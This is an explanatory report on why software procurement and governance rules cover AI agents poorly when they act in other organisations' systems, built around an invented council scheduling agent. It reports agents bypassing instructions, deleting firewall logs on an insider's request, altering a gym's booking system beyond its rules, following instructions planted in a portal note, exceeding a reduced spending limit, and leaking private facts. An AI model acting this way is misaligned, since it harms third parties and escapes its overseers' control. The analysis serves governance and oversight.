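# Limits of governance rules for AI agents that work across separate environments

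## What does it mean for an AI agent to work across environments that do not share context?

An AI agent combines a large language model with software that lets it choose and take steps toward a goal set by a person, without waiting for instructions at each step. Organisations buy agents to answer customers, process claims, write code and arrange appointments. For some of this work, an agent must use computer systems that belong to someone other than the buyer, such as a supplier's ordering portal or a partner's calendar. Each owner sets its own access rules and keeps its own records, and the reason for an action in one system is often recorded in another. Purchasing rules written for software that stays inside the buyer's systems cover only part of what such an agent does.

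### The model and the loop

A model is a trained AI system that takes in text and produces text, and one model can serve many products and customers at once. Claude Code is an agent that uses the model Claude to work on a programmer's files. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reports no consensus on the definition of an agent, but says agents commonly do some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps.

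*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written at Gradient Institute for the Australian government, applies a stricter test, counting a system as an agent only if it runs a loop. The model plans how to make progress, the system acts through its tools, the model receives the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. "Plan" here means that the model produces text that would count as planning if a person had produced it. Software around the model, which the paper calls the harness, turns the model's text into actions and the outcomes back into text. It can also hold an action until a person approves it. A further layer, the scaffold, connects the model to particular tools, files and services, and sometimes to a memory.

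Suppose an agent is asked to book a meeting room. It queries the room system, finds no rooms available on Tuesday, and tries Wednesday, another building, or an outside venue's website. Nobody specified this sequence in advance. The systems an agent uses depend partly on what earlier systems returned, so a buyer cannot identify all of them from the design.

### What fixes an agent's reach

That agent could try the outside venue only because it had a web browser. Tools are the functions a model can call, such as a search, a database update or a payment. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that a system accepts as proof that whoever presents them may enter. Together, tools and credentials set what IMDA calls the action-space, the range of things an agent can do. This is distinct from the agent's autonomy, the degree to which it decides how to do them. The same model can power an agent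 confined to a sealed test area, an agent that reads a company's own database, and an agent that changes records at another firm. Agents that operate a computer screen and browser directly have the widest reach, since they can do whatever a person at the same desk could do.

Written instructions are a weaker limit than permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber security agencies from five countries, warns that agents may bypass their own set-up instructions to reach a goal. It says that agents' privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". In one hypothetical case, an agent that installs software updates has broad write access to company files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

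Even a careful list of an agent's tools can go out of date during a task. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent may follow a link from a counterparty or call an outside service that nobody considered at design time, which makes more actions available to it than its owner approved.

Reach is also different from permission. An agent may be able to spend money without having authority to spend it for every purpose, so *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) places authority in the relationship between the agent and its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. *AuthorityLens* (2026) shows how much an agent's authority can depend on configuration. In one version of a banking system, the participant handling a case can pay directly, while in another it can only request a payment, which a separate reviewer approves. OpenAI's coding agent Codex comes with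 three settings, from asking for approval to full access. A buyer can therefore learn little from a product's name about the authority it will have.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a city council wants to arrange grab rails and ramps for residents leaving hospital. It buys a scheduling agent from a software company, which built the agent on another company's model. The agent runs on the model company's cloud. It reads the council's email, books fitters through a supplier's portal, and writes appointments into a calendar that a hospital hosts and shares with the council.

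The company that trained and supplies the model is the developer. The software company is the integrator because it builds the developer's model into its own product and sells that product. The council is the deployer because it uses the agent for its own purposes, and it is also the principal. The officer who types a request is a user acting in the council's name. The difference between user and deployer matters in practice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a user may ask for something the deployer's policy prohibits, and that a deployer may expose tools that a particular user has no right to use.

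An environment is a set of computer systems with one owner, who sets the access rules and keeps the records. Technical papers often use the word more loosely, for anything an agent can observe and change. The council's agent works in four environments: the developer's cloud, the council's email, the supplier's portal and the hospital's calendar. The hospital has no contract with the integrator or the developer, and may not know that either exists.

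Context is the information that gives an action its meaning and limits: who asked for it, for what purpose, with what authority and under what duties. Suppose a council officer emails, "Please get the rails fitted on Thursday, if the ward confirms she is coming home." The agent finds no free slot on Thursday, so it books one on Wednesday and enters "rail fitting, Wednesday 10:00, confirmed" in the hospital's calendar. Every login was valid, but the condition about the ward appears only in the council's email, so a nurse who reads "confirmed" may think the discharge is settled.

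| Environment | Who sets the rules | Who keeps the logs | What that party cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's cloud | Developer | Developer: model inputs, outputs and tool calls | Whether the fitter came, or what hospital staff did with the entry |
| Council email | Council | Council: messages opened and sent | How the model chose the slot; the supplier's and hospital's internal records |
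| Supplier's portal | Supplier | Supplier: logins and bookings | The email behind the booking, and its condition |
| Hospital calendar | Hospital | Hospital: entries and edits | Who asked for the visit, and which model produced the entry |

The integrator has no row of its own. It wrote the agent's instructions and chose its tools, but it hosts none of the four systems and depends on the other parties for records. Reid and colleagues use the term cross-organisational opacity for the general condition in which logs, identity systems and monitoring each stay on one side of a boundary and are not connected by default. They treat a buyer and the vendor that runs its agent as jointly deploying a single agent. On that reading, the council and its vendors could look like one governed system, which is true of the agent but not of the portal or the calendar.

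### Four ways in which capability persists

Suppose the council ends its contract after six months. Persistent capability is an ability to act that an agent keeps after the task, approval or contract it was granted for has ended. It can take four forms, and each needs a different remedy.

The model still serves other deployments. It may already power the supplier's customer-service agent or a tool on the hospital's wards, and the council's decision affects neither. Those agents do not inherit the council's logins, so the model's use elsewhere does not preserve access to council email. But they do share the model's behaviour. Reid and colleagues note that one agent design can run as many separate instances, so a single flaw can recur identically in all of them, which has no real parallel in a workforce of employees who think independently.

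The supplier issued the portal login, so it can stay valid until the supplier cancels it, whatever the council has decided. A change of authority can also fail to reach an agent in the middle of a task. In a constructed example from the same authors, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, then notices during several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. Because the agent checked its authority only at the start, it closes a deal above the new limit. The Australian Signals Directorate describes how an intruder can exploit a stale approval when a system checks permissions only at start-up. Sub-agents that an agent has started to handle parts of a job can also keep running after somebody shuts down the agent that created them.

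An agent's memory can carry over between tasks. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes an agent's temporary working state from its persistent memory. Designers give some agents persistent memory so that the model can draw on earlier interactions. If the council's agent has it, a note that a resident is at dialysis on Monday mornings could remain on the developer's cloud after the council has deleted the email containing that information. If several principals share a memory store or a working context, one principal's data can appear in another's task.

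The effects of an agent's actions remain after the agent has gone. The fitter's booking and the calendar entry both stand, and a rule that the agent set up to forward certain emails would keep forwarding them with no model involved. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), relaying an ABC News report of 10 August, described an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. This is a single press report, but it illustrates Reid and colleagues' general point that once an action has taken effect in another organisation's systems, the organisation that started it cannot reverse it alone. Cancelling the assistant's login, for example, would not have restored the customer's place. The organisation has to ask, use a dispute process or go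 to law, all of which happen at human speed.

### Why the environments are separate

Most of the gaps in the table are deliberate, not faults that the four owners should fix by pooling their records.

Security is the clearest reason to keep environments separate. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical attack in which someone compromises a scheduling component inside a customer-support agent. Because the company has separated its agents poorly, the attacker then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Separating the council's email from the hospital's calendar stops the same kind of movement between organisations.

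Privacy is another reason environments do not share context. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that the documents, messages and calendars business agents work on carry limits on who may see the data, where it may be stored and how long anyone may keep it. A hospital that opened its discharge records to help a council's agent schedule better would probably break several of these limits. Telling the agent to keep the records private may not be enough. Citing two benchmark studies, Reid and colleagues report that agents told to withhold private context routinely disclose it while doing useful work, for instance by relaying a third party's availability, which is close to a scheduling agent's purpose.

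Competition is another reason environments do not share context. A supplier has good reason to hide its lowest acceptable price from a buyer's agent, and rival suppliers that pooled such information could end up coordinating prices. Some sharing is still possible. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the interbank messaging network, 13 banks improved fraud detection by exchanging patterns without sharing their customer data.

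Some barriers are less well justified. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that many online services block agents under rules designed for older kinds of bot. It proposes that people should ordinarily be able to use a service through an agent they have authorised, and that a platform that restricts agents should point to concrete or reasonably expected harms. In return, agents should disclose their principal and purpose. This argument is about access, so a platform could accept it in full and still keep its records closed. However, the disclosure duty would give the platform a little context on each visit, which is more than the hospital gets in the council example.

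### How common such agents are

To describe the market in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that sell agents. Two kinds of deployment dominated. Organisations used agents internally for work that a person could review or a program could check, especially coding. For dealing with people outside the organisation, they used tightly limited agents that, for example, turned submitted documents into structured data, or answered customers from a handbook and refused when it had no answer. Often only one agent was active at a time.

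The authors say that deliberate coordination between agents was rare within a single organisation, and they had yet to see firms connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. It also seems rare between organisations, judging by their examples. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, and HappyRobot's negotiate freight rates for DHL and others, but the other party is still human, or mostly so. Payments are further along. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some cardholders authorise an agent to buy for them, and the merchant and the banks can each recognise that an agent made the purchase.

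These findings deserve modest weight because the authors thank ten people for the consultations, give no counts, and call the result a snapshot. They also warn that a firm may believe its agent is dealing with people when a customer has sent their own agent.

These findings are also hard to use for judging how often agents leave their buyers' systems. Reid and colleagues analyse failures between two or more agents, and they describe coordination between agents as rare. The council's agent is not connected to any other agent, yet it works in three environments that the council does not own. Coding agents on long tasks already do something similar when they call outside services that nobody has vetted, and a survey of links between agents would miss these calls.

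## Which assumptions behind software procurement rules fail for AI agents?

An organisation that buys software usually specifies what the product must do, assesses the risks, tests the product, approves it for use on its systems, controls later changes, audits the vendor and eventually ends the contract. Each step relies on an assumption about how software behaves, and an agent like the council's scheduler violates all of these assumptions to some degree. The buyer can fix much of this with better contract terms, at least inside its own systems, but those terms do far less for the supplier and the hospital, whose systems the agent enters and who are not parties to the contract.

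The US federal government publishes rules for each step. The main text is the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). It covers contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025 and later renewals of older contracts. It excludes the intelligence agencies and AI bought as part of a national security system. In July 2026, the OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, still described the memorandum as setting federal requirements. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many federal agencies, has since issued its own AI contract clause. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gave the clause's start date as 19 October. A local council would follow different rules but go through similar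 steps.

### Specification and risk assessment

Under the memorandum, agencies "must identify reasonably foreseeable use cases" early in a purchase. A team of officials lists the risks and judges whether the system is likely to have a high-impact use. A use is high-impact if the system's output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to services. These steps assume that a buyer can list a product's functions in advance.

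A buyer of ordinary scheduling software can list everything it does, because each function has a button or a setting. The purpose of the council's agent can also be stated in one line, but its actions depend on what other systems return, as in the room-booking example. The council will also find it hard to judge the impact of those actions. A calendar entry that only records a fitter's visit is routine administration, but the same entry has a high impact if a nurse treats it as confirmation that a patient can go home. The council has no control over how nurses use the calendar.

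According to Reid and colleagues, conventional risk management asks approvers to assess each new activity from a complete list before deployment. An agent with a broad remit has no such list, and its behaviour can vary from one run to the next, so approvers would be signing off on actions that nobody can characterise. Reid and colleagues say that many agentic systems never get past the experimental stage for this reason, but they give no numbers, so it is unclear how common these refusals are.

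Buyers usually respond by restricting the agent until they can list everything it might do. This is reasonable for processing documents or following a fixed booking routine, but the council would lose some of the flexibility it wanted from an agent. Reid and colleagues raise two alternatives. An organisation could approve each plan the agent proposes instead of approving the agent, or it could treat the agent like an apprentice and allow it more freedom as evidence of good work builds up. Approving plans would only partly help the council, because the agent revises its plan whenever a slot turns out to be full. Reid and colleagues also point out that the comparison with an apprentice is flawed, because an employer can discipline a person but nobody can sanction an AI system or hold it answerable.

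Offices acquire some agents without any specification. The memorandum exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text, if they have substantial other purposes. Reid and colleagues observe that suppliers are adding agent functions to everyday office suites, which gives non-technical staff access to them by default. An office could therefore acquire an agent through an update to software it bought years earlier.

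GSA has partly closed this gap. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, its clause explicitly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, but not AI that a contractor uses internally, unless the government receives or has access to the tool or the contracting officer decides otherwise. Under a similar rule, the council might not be told about an agent that the fitting company used to run its own side of the portal.

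### Acceptance testing

The Office of Management and Budget requires agencies, as far as practicable, to "test proposed solutions to understand the capabilities and limitations" of what vendors offer. For independent evaluations, an agency must use data that it has defined itself. The data should resemble what the system will handle in use, and the vendor should not have access to it. This approach assumes that the system will behave in use as it did in the test. It works well for a program that sorts invoices, because the agency can test it on a thousand invoices, count the errors, and expect much the same result next month.

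An agent can behave differently each time it attempts the same task. A language model can produce different text from the same input, and Reid and colleagues note that small changes in the wording of a request can also alter the result. The systems around the agent also respond differently from day to day. A buyer therefore learns little from a single successful run and has to estimate the failure rate from many runs.

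Showing that an agent rarely fails takes more runs than a sales demonstration is likely to include. An agent that completes 100 independent test bookings without an error could still have a true failure rate of 3 per cent, because an agent with that rate would complete 100 bookings without an error about one time in 20. At that rate, a council that makes 5,000 bookings a year would have about 150 faulty ones. To rule out failure rates above 0.1 per cent by the same standard, the council would need about 3,000 test bookings without an error.

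The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use. The memorandum advises agencies to seek demonstrations that reflect the "intended real-world operating environment, including the specific characteristics of agency networks". The council can copy its own email system, but it cannot copy the hospital's ward staff, and a test on the live calendar would show them false appointments. In a copy of the calendar, the council could check that the agent formats entries correctly, but the problem with the word "confirmed" would appear only when a nurse read it.

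### Security approval

Any AI system operated by or for an agency "must receive an authorization to operate from an appropriate agency official" before deployment. In granting this authorisation, a senior official formally accepts the risk of running a particular system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology describes the process in its Risk Management Framework, SP 800-37, and the FedRAMP programme adapts it for cloud services. Both depend on an authorisation boundary, the line around the systems that an approval covers. Officials examine the controls inside the boundary and the connections that cross it, assuming that this will contain the system's effects.

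If the council used this method, its email and the agent would lie inside the boundary, and the supplier's portal and the hospital's calendar would lie outside it as connections. An official could check that the agent logs in securely and that data is encrypted in transit. The entry "rail fitting, Wednesday 10:00, confirmed" would pass every such check. Any harm would come from how a reader in another organisation interprets the entry, which a security review does not examine. An agent with a browser may also visit a site that nobody listed as a connection.

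Private companies often make the same assumption. *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), from the international law firm Mayer Brown, describes an arrangement in which a company contracts directly for an agent platform and either hosts it or has the provider host it. Many companies like this arrangement, largely because their privacy and security rules favour "inputs and outputs remaining within the company environments". Keeping them there protects the text that staff send to a model and the text that comes back, but it does not suit an agent whose most useful output is a booking in somebody else's system.

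The US armed forces struggle to reuse an approval from one setting in another, even within one department. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, reports that an AI tool approved for the Army's main network needs a separate assessment before soldiers can use it in the field. If the Air Force has certified a system that predicts engine faults and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships, Navy testers don't even have to review the Air Force's evidence.

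Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, treats these repeated assessments mainly as a cause of delay, but for the hospital a separate assessment would be a protection it lacks. The Army and Navy can review a tool because somebody proposes to put it on their networks. Nobody installs the council's agent at the hospital. It logs in to the shared calendar like any other user, so the hospital has no obvious occasion to assess it.

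### Change control

A memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards "before deploying a new version of an AI system or service", or return to the old version if the new one falls short. It also asks agencies to consider requiring notice of new features. Both are recommendations, so an agency could follow the memorandum and sign a contract that includes neither. Both also assume that changes arrive as versions with known release dates, and that the buyer can refuse them.

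Some changes to an agent have a release date, such as when the developer replaces the model or the integrator rewrites the agent's instructions. Other changes happen without one. If the agent has a persistent memory, each task can alter how it handles the next. The supplier may also redesign its portal, in which case an ordinary scheduling program would probably stop working and the error would alert somebody. An agent may be able to work out the new form, but if it fills in a field wrongly, nobody receives an error message.

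Public bodies may struggle to notice when an agent changes through its own memory or because of someone else's portal. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) draws on interviews with six German officials in six agencies: three federal, two state and one municipal. Data protection, cyber security and accessibility each had a dedicated unit or individual, often separate from the rest of the organisation and able to veto a project. Project teams consulted these units at specific points, such as the start of a project, the use of a new kind of data, a move from trial to prototype or the addition of a feature. The agencies generally did not treat oversight as a continuing process after approval. Some interviewees admitted scaling back their projects before approaching the compliance units. Such changes to an agent would not trigger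 any of these consultations.

The study is small. The researchers recruited every interviewee through a course on AI in the public sector that the first author coordinated, so officials with an interest in AI are probably over-represented. The findings describe the oversight of digital projects in general, so the claim that agents will put the same arrangements under more strain is a plausible inference. The researchers also caution that the results do not apply directly to other countries.

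Approval can fall behind even when developers release changes as distinct versions. In January 2026, the US Secretary of War (formerly Secretary of Defense) ordered officials to make the latest models deployable within 30 days of their public release. Courtney says an authorisation to operate usually takes three to six months or longer, but cites no data for that range. On those figures, approval would come two to five months or more after the deadline, and the developer might well have released another model by then.

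### Audit

Contracts under the federal memorandum must give the agency "the ability to regularly monitor and evaluate" an AI system, for example every quarter. Vendors must also give the agency the access and time it needs to complete its own tests. These powers are useful, but they assume the buyer and its vendor hold the relevant records.

Suppose the council audits its integrator, which obtains the developer's logs. The logs show no error, so the task appears to have succeeded. Any sign that it went wrong, such as a ward preparing a discharge too early, is in the hospital's records. The audit would overstate how well the agent performs, and auditing more often would only repeat the mistake. Shared logs would help, but no buyer can create them alone.

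The vendor's records can also reveal the buyer's non-public activities. FedScoop reports that the GSA clause defines "government usage context" as information that exists because the government used AI, and that reveals how the government works or supports a material inference about its non-public activities. An agent that reads email and makes bookings will generate a lot of this information. Even if the council never sent its integrator a confidential document, someone with the agent's logs could work out how many residents were leaving hospital and how long they waited for rails.

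### Termination

Under the memorandum, an agency that decides not to extend a contract should settle with the vendor its "ongoing rights and access to any data or derived products". This is meant to keep the agency from losing something it has paid for. The guidance on closing a contract includes no instruction to find and cancel the product's access to other organisations' systems. Ordinary software seldom has much access of this kind, so a buyer could usually assume that its exposure ended with the contract.

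Other parts of the memorandum do limit what a vendor can keep. It says agencies should let vendors keep government information only when the contract's purposes reasonably require it. Contracts must also permanently prohibit vendors from using non-public government data to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's consent. Similar terms would cover a memory that the council's agent had built up on the developer's cloud, but would leave the portal login and the existing bookings in place.

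The GSA clause lets the government stop using a model faster, by suspending it "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with performance problems. A council with the same right and the technical means to enforce it could prevent new bookings within minutes, but its staff would still have to ring the supplier and the hospital about existing bookings.

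### Continuous authorisation

Procurement officials can reply that they are free to keep reviewing an agent after approving it, demand notice of model changes, read its logs and narrow its permissions. Some of this is already standard practice in military software.

Under continuous authorisation, an official approves the process that produces software releases instead of approving each release. The official examines how a team builds, tests and monitors its software, and the authorisation lasts as long as the monitoring gives acceptable results. The US military includes continuous authorisation in the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of procedures for buying software in frequent small releases. For an agent, continuous authorisation has a clear advantage over a single approval, because a decline in performance could prompt a review even if nobody had released a new version.

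In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the pathway gives staff enough help to buy AI. They traced two hypothetical purchases, one of an AI-enabled system and one of conventional software, through the planning documents and decisions that the pathway requires. At each point they recorded whether the official guidance offered explicit, partial or no support. The guidance was consistently good on general cyber security and on building software in modules, but weak or absent on managing training data, tracing a model's origins, deciding when to retrain and dealing with a gradual loss of performance.

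The last two gaps matter most here because continuous authorisation depends on knowing what to monitor and when to act. Supplementary guidance fills some of the gaps, but staff have to find it, and Lugo and Davis list 20 documents that may apply to a software purchase. They recommend adding a branch for AI to the existing pathway. Their study tests the written instructions, not the results of real purchases. They assess eight properties of AI, including drift, supply chains and hardware, but none concerns actions in another organisation's systems.

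Continuous oversight also requires staff. Schmitz and colleagues recommend giving more of the work to the departments that use an agent, with some central coordination. Interviewees who had worked in mixed teams of project and compliance staff reported more success. But interviewees also said staff outside digital units had heavy workloads and limited digital skills, and tended to see oversight duties as a burden.

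Reid and colleagues warn that a stream of approval requests wears reviewers down until they approve by reflex. They suggest reserving human review for, for example, irreversible or high-impact actions, and capping each reviewer's workload. Organisations can also plant known errors in the queue and measure how many the reviewers catch. The council could adopt all of this cheaply, perhaps by having an officer check only the entries the agent writes into the hospital's calendar. That officer would have a fair chance of noticing that the ward had not yet confirmed the discharge.

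### What better contract terms fix

*Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies six clauses in standard online software contracts that suit agents poorly. It recommends borrowing from business process outsourcing, in which a company hires a provider whose staff carry out work such as payroll. An outsourcing contract defines the service, limits how the provider performs it and allocates liability if the service fails. This model suits the council, which is buying completed appointments more than it is buying a program.

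Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026), published on 17 November, gives a detailed list of terms. One of them, the authorised action profile, addresses the problem of specification well. It records the agent's business purpose, the systems and data it may use, what it may do alone, what needs a person's approval and what is prohibited. The council still cannot list everything its agent might do, but it can list what the agent is allowed to do and treat the rest as a breach. The integrator would have to enforce the profile through the agent's permissions, not only through written instructions.

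The table applies the main terms to the council's agent.

| Contract term | What the council gains | What the term leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised action profile | A fixed list to test and audit against | The hospital had no say in the list and may never see it |
| Least privilege, with access granted only when a task needs it | Fewer systems and records within the agent's reach | The supplier and the hospital decide what their own logins allow |
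| Transaction caps and rate limits | A smaller worst case | One misleading calendar entry falls within any cap |
| Human approval before an action | A chance to catch the missing condition about the ward | The approver cannot see how ward staff read the calendar |
| Logs that allow staff to reconstruct what the agent did | Proof of whether the agent kept to its profile | The logs stop at the edge of the hospital's systems |
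| Rollback | The means to restore the council's own records | Ward staff may already have acted on the entry |
| Allocation of liability | A claim against the integrator | The hospital ordinarily has no claim under a contract it did not sign |

The right-hand column follows largely from the general rule that a contract places duties only on those who agree to it. The integrator can promise the council that the agent will never overwrite a hospital entry, and can pay damages if it does. But neither can use that contract to make the hospital keep logs, check an entry before relying on it or restore a deleted appointment. Mayer Brown counts actions in third-party systems as part of an agent's autonomy, but the controls it lists work through the company, its provider and the agent's users, and the hospital is none of these.

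Buyers can require a contractor to pass some duties on to its subcontractors. FedScoop reports that GSA narrowed this requirement to subcontractors that handle government data. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia had argued over the summer that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". His principle makes sense where the danger is a leak, but it suits agents less well because an agent can do harm by changing a record in another system without taking any of the buyer's data there. Even the broader requirement would not cover the hospital, because it is not a subcontractor.

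Contract remedies can also be slow. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes new defence guidance that gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice that a model's output may have breached federal rules on accuracy and ideological neutrality. Three weeks may be reasonable for a dispute about what a model wrote, but at 5,000 bookings a year, the council's agent would make nearly 300 more in that time. The council therefore needs a way to stop the agent before any contract dispute begins.

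Other law firms are cautious about how much their own drafting can achieve. Stoel Rives' *Securing and Contracting Agentic AI* warns that excellent clauses can become a "Potemkin village", impressive but with little behind them, because an agent needs active monitoring. It advises clients to negotiate independent audits of both the developer and the deployer. Bristows' *Contracting for agentic AI and AI procurement* treats contractual protection as one part of managing risk, alongside internal rules for deploying, monitoring and stopping an agent. This is professional advice, not evidence that such terms reduce harm.

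The council can also approach the supplier and the hospital directly, since there are only two of them and both already share a system with it. A short agreement with each could settle what "confirmed" means in the calendar, who cancels the agent's logins when the contract ends and whom to call about a suspicious entry. Making such agreements possible is probably the best practical reason to keep the list of systems in an agent's profile short. If the agent has an unrestricted browser, the council loses this option, because it cannot make agreements with the owners of websites it does not know the agent will visit.

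## What is lost when an agent crosses from one environment to another?

When the council's agent moves from the council's email to the supplier's portal, it carries text without the rules that governed it. Four things can go missing: the current limits on the agent's authority, the agreed meaning of the words it uses, the purposes and duties attached to the data it carries, and the knowledge of whether it is acting on a live system or a test. Giving the agent more context would prevent some of the resulting errors, but it would also expose private information to more people and systems.

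### Authority

Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent buying server hardware from suppliers' agents in an online marketplace. During a negotiation, the company cuts the agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 in its identity and access management system, which records what each employee and agent may do. The agent read its limit only at the start, so it is still working from $20,000. If it then accepts an offer of $14,000, it exceeds its current limit, and the seller has no reason to know either limit.

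The agent should have reread the limit immediately before accepting. The $14,000 offer exceeded the $10,000 limit, so the agent would have had to refuse it or ask for approval. Reid and colleagues recommend repeating the check at every privileged action, especially after a delay or a handoff. A check each morning would be weaker, since the company could change the limit at noon.

Where the limit is checked matters as well as when. An agent that is only told in writing to look up its limit may fail to do so. If the company's ordering system refuses any order above the current limit, the agent cannot skip the check, but this works only for orders that pass through that system. An agent that can close a deal by sending a message in the marketplace can commit the company before any order reaches the ordering system.

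Once the deal is closed, cutting the agent's limit to zero does not cancel the order. The seller has its own record of the sale and may already have shipped the hardware or committed subcontractors. The company has to either persuade the seller to cancel or use the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period would help, but the company cannot introduce one alone. Whether the sale binds the company is a legal question. The example is constructed, so it illustrates how this failure would happen but is not evidence of how often it does.

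An agent can also misuse authority that is up to date. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a case from a commercial computer service. The service's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory held the customers' billing file. A user who had no right to access that file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid and let the compiler overwrite the billing data.

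The council's agent could make the same mistake. It has the hospital's permission to edit the shared calendar, but the fitting company does not. If a fitter types "please move the ward visit to 3 pm" into the portal's notes, the agent may treat the note as an instruction and edit the calendar, and the hospital's system would record only a valid login.

Hardy's remedy was to make the user hand over a permission along with the file name, so that the compiler could write only where that user could. Programmers call this kind of permission a capability. Applying the idea to a language model is harder, because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text. Reid and colleagues add that developers do not generally train models to question the authority behind a prompt. The integrator can still enforce a rule outside the model, such as one that prevents anything read in the supplier's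 portal from triggering a change in the hospital's calendar. For requests that pass through several agents, Reid and colleagues advise narrowing the permissions at each step. Between organisations, this requires credentials that both sides can check.

### Meaning

Two organisations can agree on what an agent may do and still misunderstand each other. Reid and colleagues note that terms such as "deadline" and "authorised" can have different practical meanings on each side of an exchange. If the council's agent orders rails with a Thursday deadline, the council may mean that a fitter must finish by then, while the supplier's system may treat Thursday as the last day for dispatch. "Authorised" might mean to the council that an officer has approved the budget, and to the supplier that it can start cutting the rails. Neither system reports an error, because each has received a valid entry.

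A fixed form can prevent misunderstandings that come from missing information. In another constructed example from the same authors, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney and a hotel near a conference. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as a sentence. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had filled in a form with fields for departure airport and cabin class, the booking agent would have found both fields empty and asked.

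A form helps less when one side fills in a field and the other misreads it. The hospital's calendar already has a field for an appointment's status, and the agent entered "confirmed" there. The two organisations need to define the word or avoid it. For example, "fitter to finish by 5 pm on Thursday" leaves less room for error than "deadline: Thursday". Reid and colleagues also suggest that both agents restate the terms of a deal in a fixed structure before committing, which gives people on each side a chance to notice a difference.

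In one cited study, about one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents, including failures to ask for clarification. Those agents were meant to work together. Agents from separate organisations may do worse, since nobody designed or tested them as a pair, but the study did not measure this.

### Purpose and duties attached to data

A patient who tells a nurse about an illness expects the nurse to tell the doctor, but not the patient's employer. Labelling the illness "private" does not capture this expectation, because sharing it is proper in one case and improper in the other. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built a theory on such cases in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). *Loose Lips* (2026) summarises the theory's central claim as being that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the social setting where the information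 originated.

The theory in its usual form describes any flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition on which the information passes, such as confidentiality or consent). A change in any one of them can make an acceptable flow unacceptable.

A resident tells the council that she has dialysis on Monday mornings, so that nobody will visit while she is out. The agent later copies her sentence into the notes for a booking on the supplier's portal.

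| Parameter | The resident tells the council | The agent tells the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The resident | The council, through its agent |
| Recipient | The council's care staff | The supplier and its fitters |
| Subject | The resident | The resident |
| Type of information | Medical treatment and its timing | Medical treatment and its timing |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to arrange her care | None stated |

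The fitter needs to know when the resident is out, but not why. "Not available on Monday mornings" would be enough, and it would change the type of information from medical treatment to availability. The agent could write that if it recognised that the supplier should not learn about the dialysis, but nothing in her sentence indicates this.

Reid and colleagues call this a data obligation failure, in which information reaches another organisation without the consent, confidentiality or other conditions that had applied to it. The council can ask the supplier to delete the note, but it cannot delete the note directly or reverse anything the supplier's software has done with it. Data protection law may add duties for both organisations.

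The agent first transfers information before it opens the portal, when it sends the email to the developer's cloud for the model to read. *Need to Know* (2026) also applies the five parameters to this step. The user is the sender, the remote model is the recipient, and the transmission principle is that only information the task needs may be sent. By that standard, the model should receive the resident's free times but perhaps not the word "dialysis".

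### Experiments on whether agents respect these limits

Several groups have built tests based on contextual integrity. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) checks whether models with a memory of someone's life reveal only the facts that a given task requires. It uses ten invented people, who have on average 147 personal facts and about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. The model receives all of a person's facts and writes a message to a named recipient, five times for each task.

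The researchers measured completeness and the violation rate. Completeness is the average share of the necessary facts that a message included. The violation rate is the share of sensitive facts that the model revealed at least once, across all tasks and all five attempts, in a task where they did not belong. A fact revealed in one message therefore counts as much as a fact revealed in every message.

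GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate, 15 per cent, but included only 44 per cent of the necessary facts. Qwen-3 32B had the highest violation rate, 69 per cent, and included 58 per cent of the facts. GPT-5 included almost as many, 57 per cent, with a violation rate of 25 per cent, so a model can be useful without leaking heavily. In one message, a model negotiating a lease told the landlord that the tenant's nursing licence was suspended.

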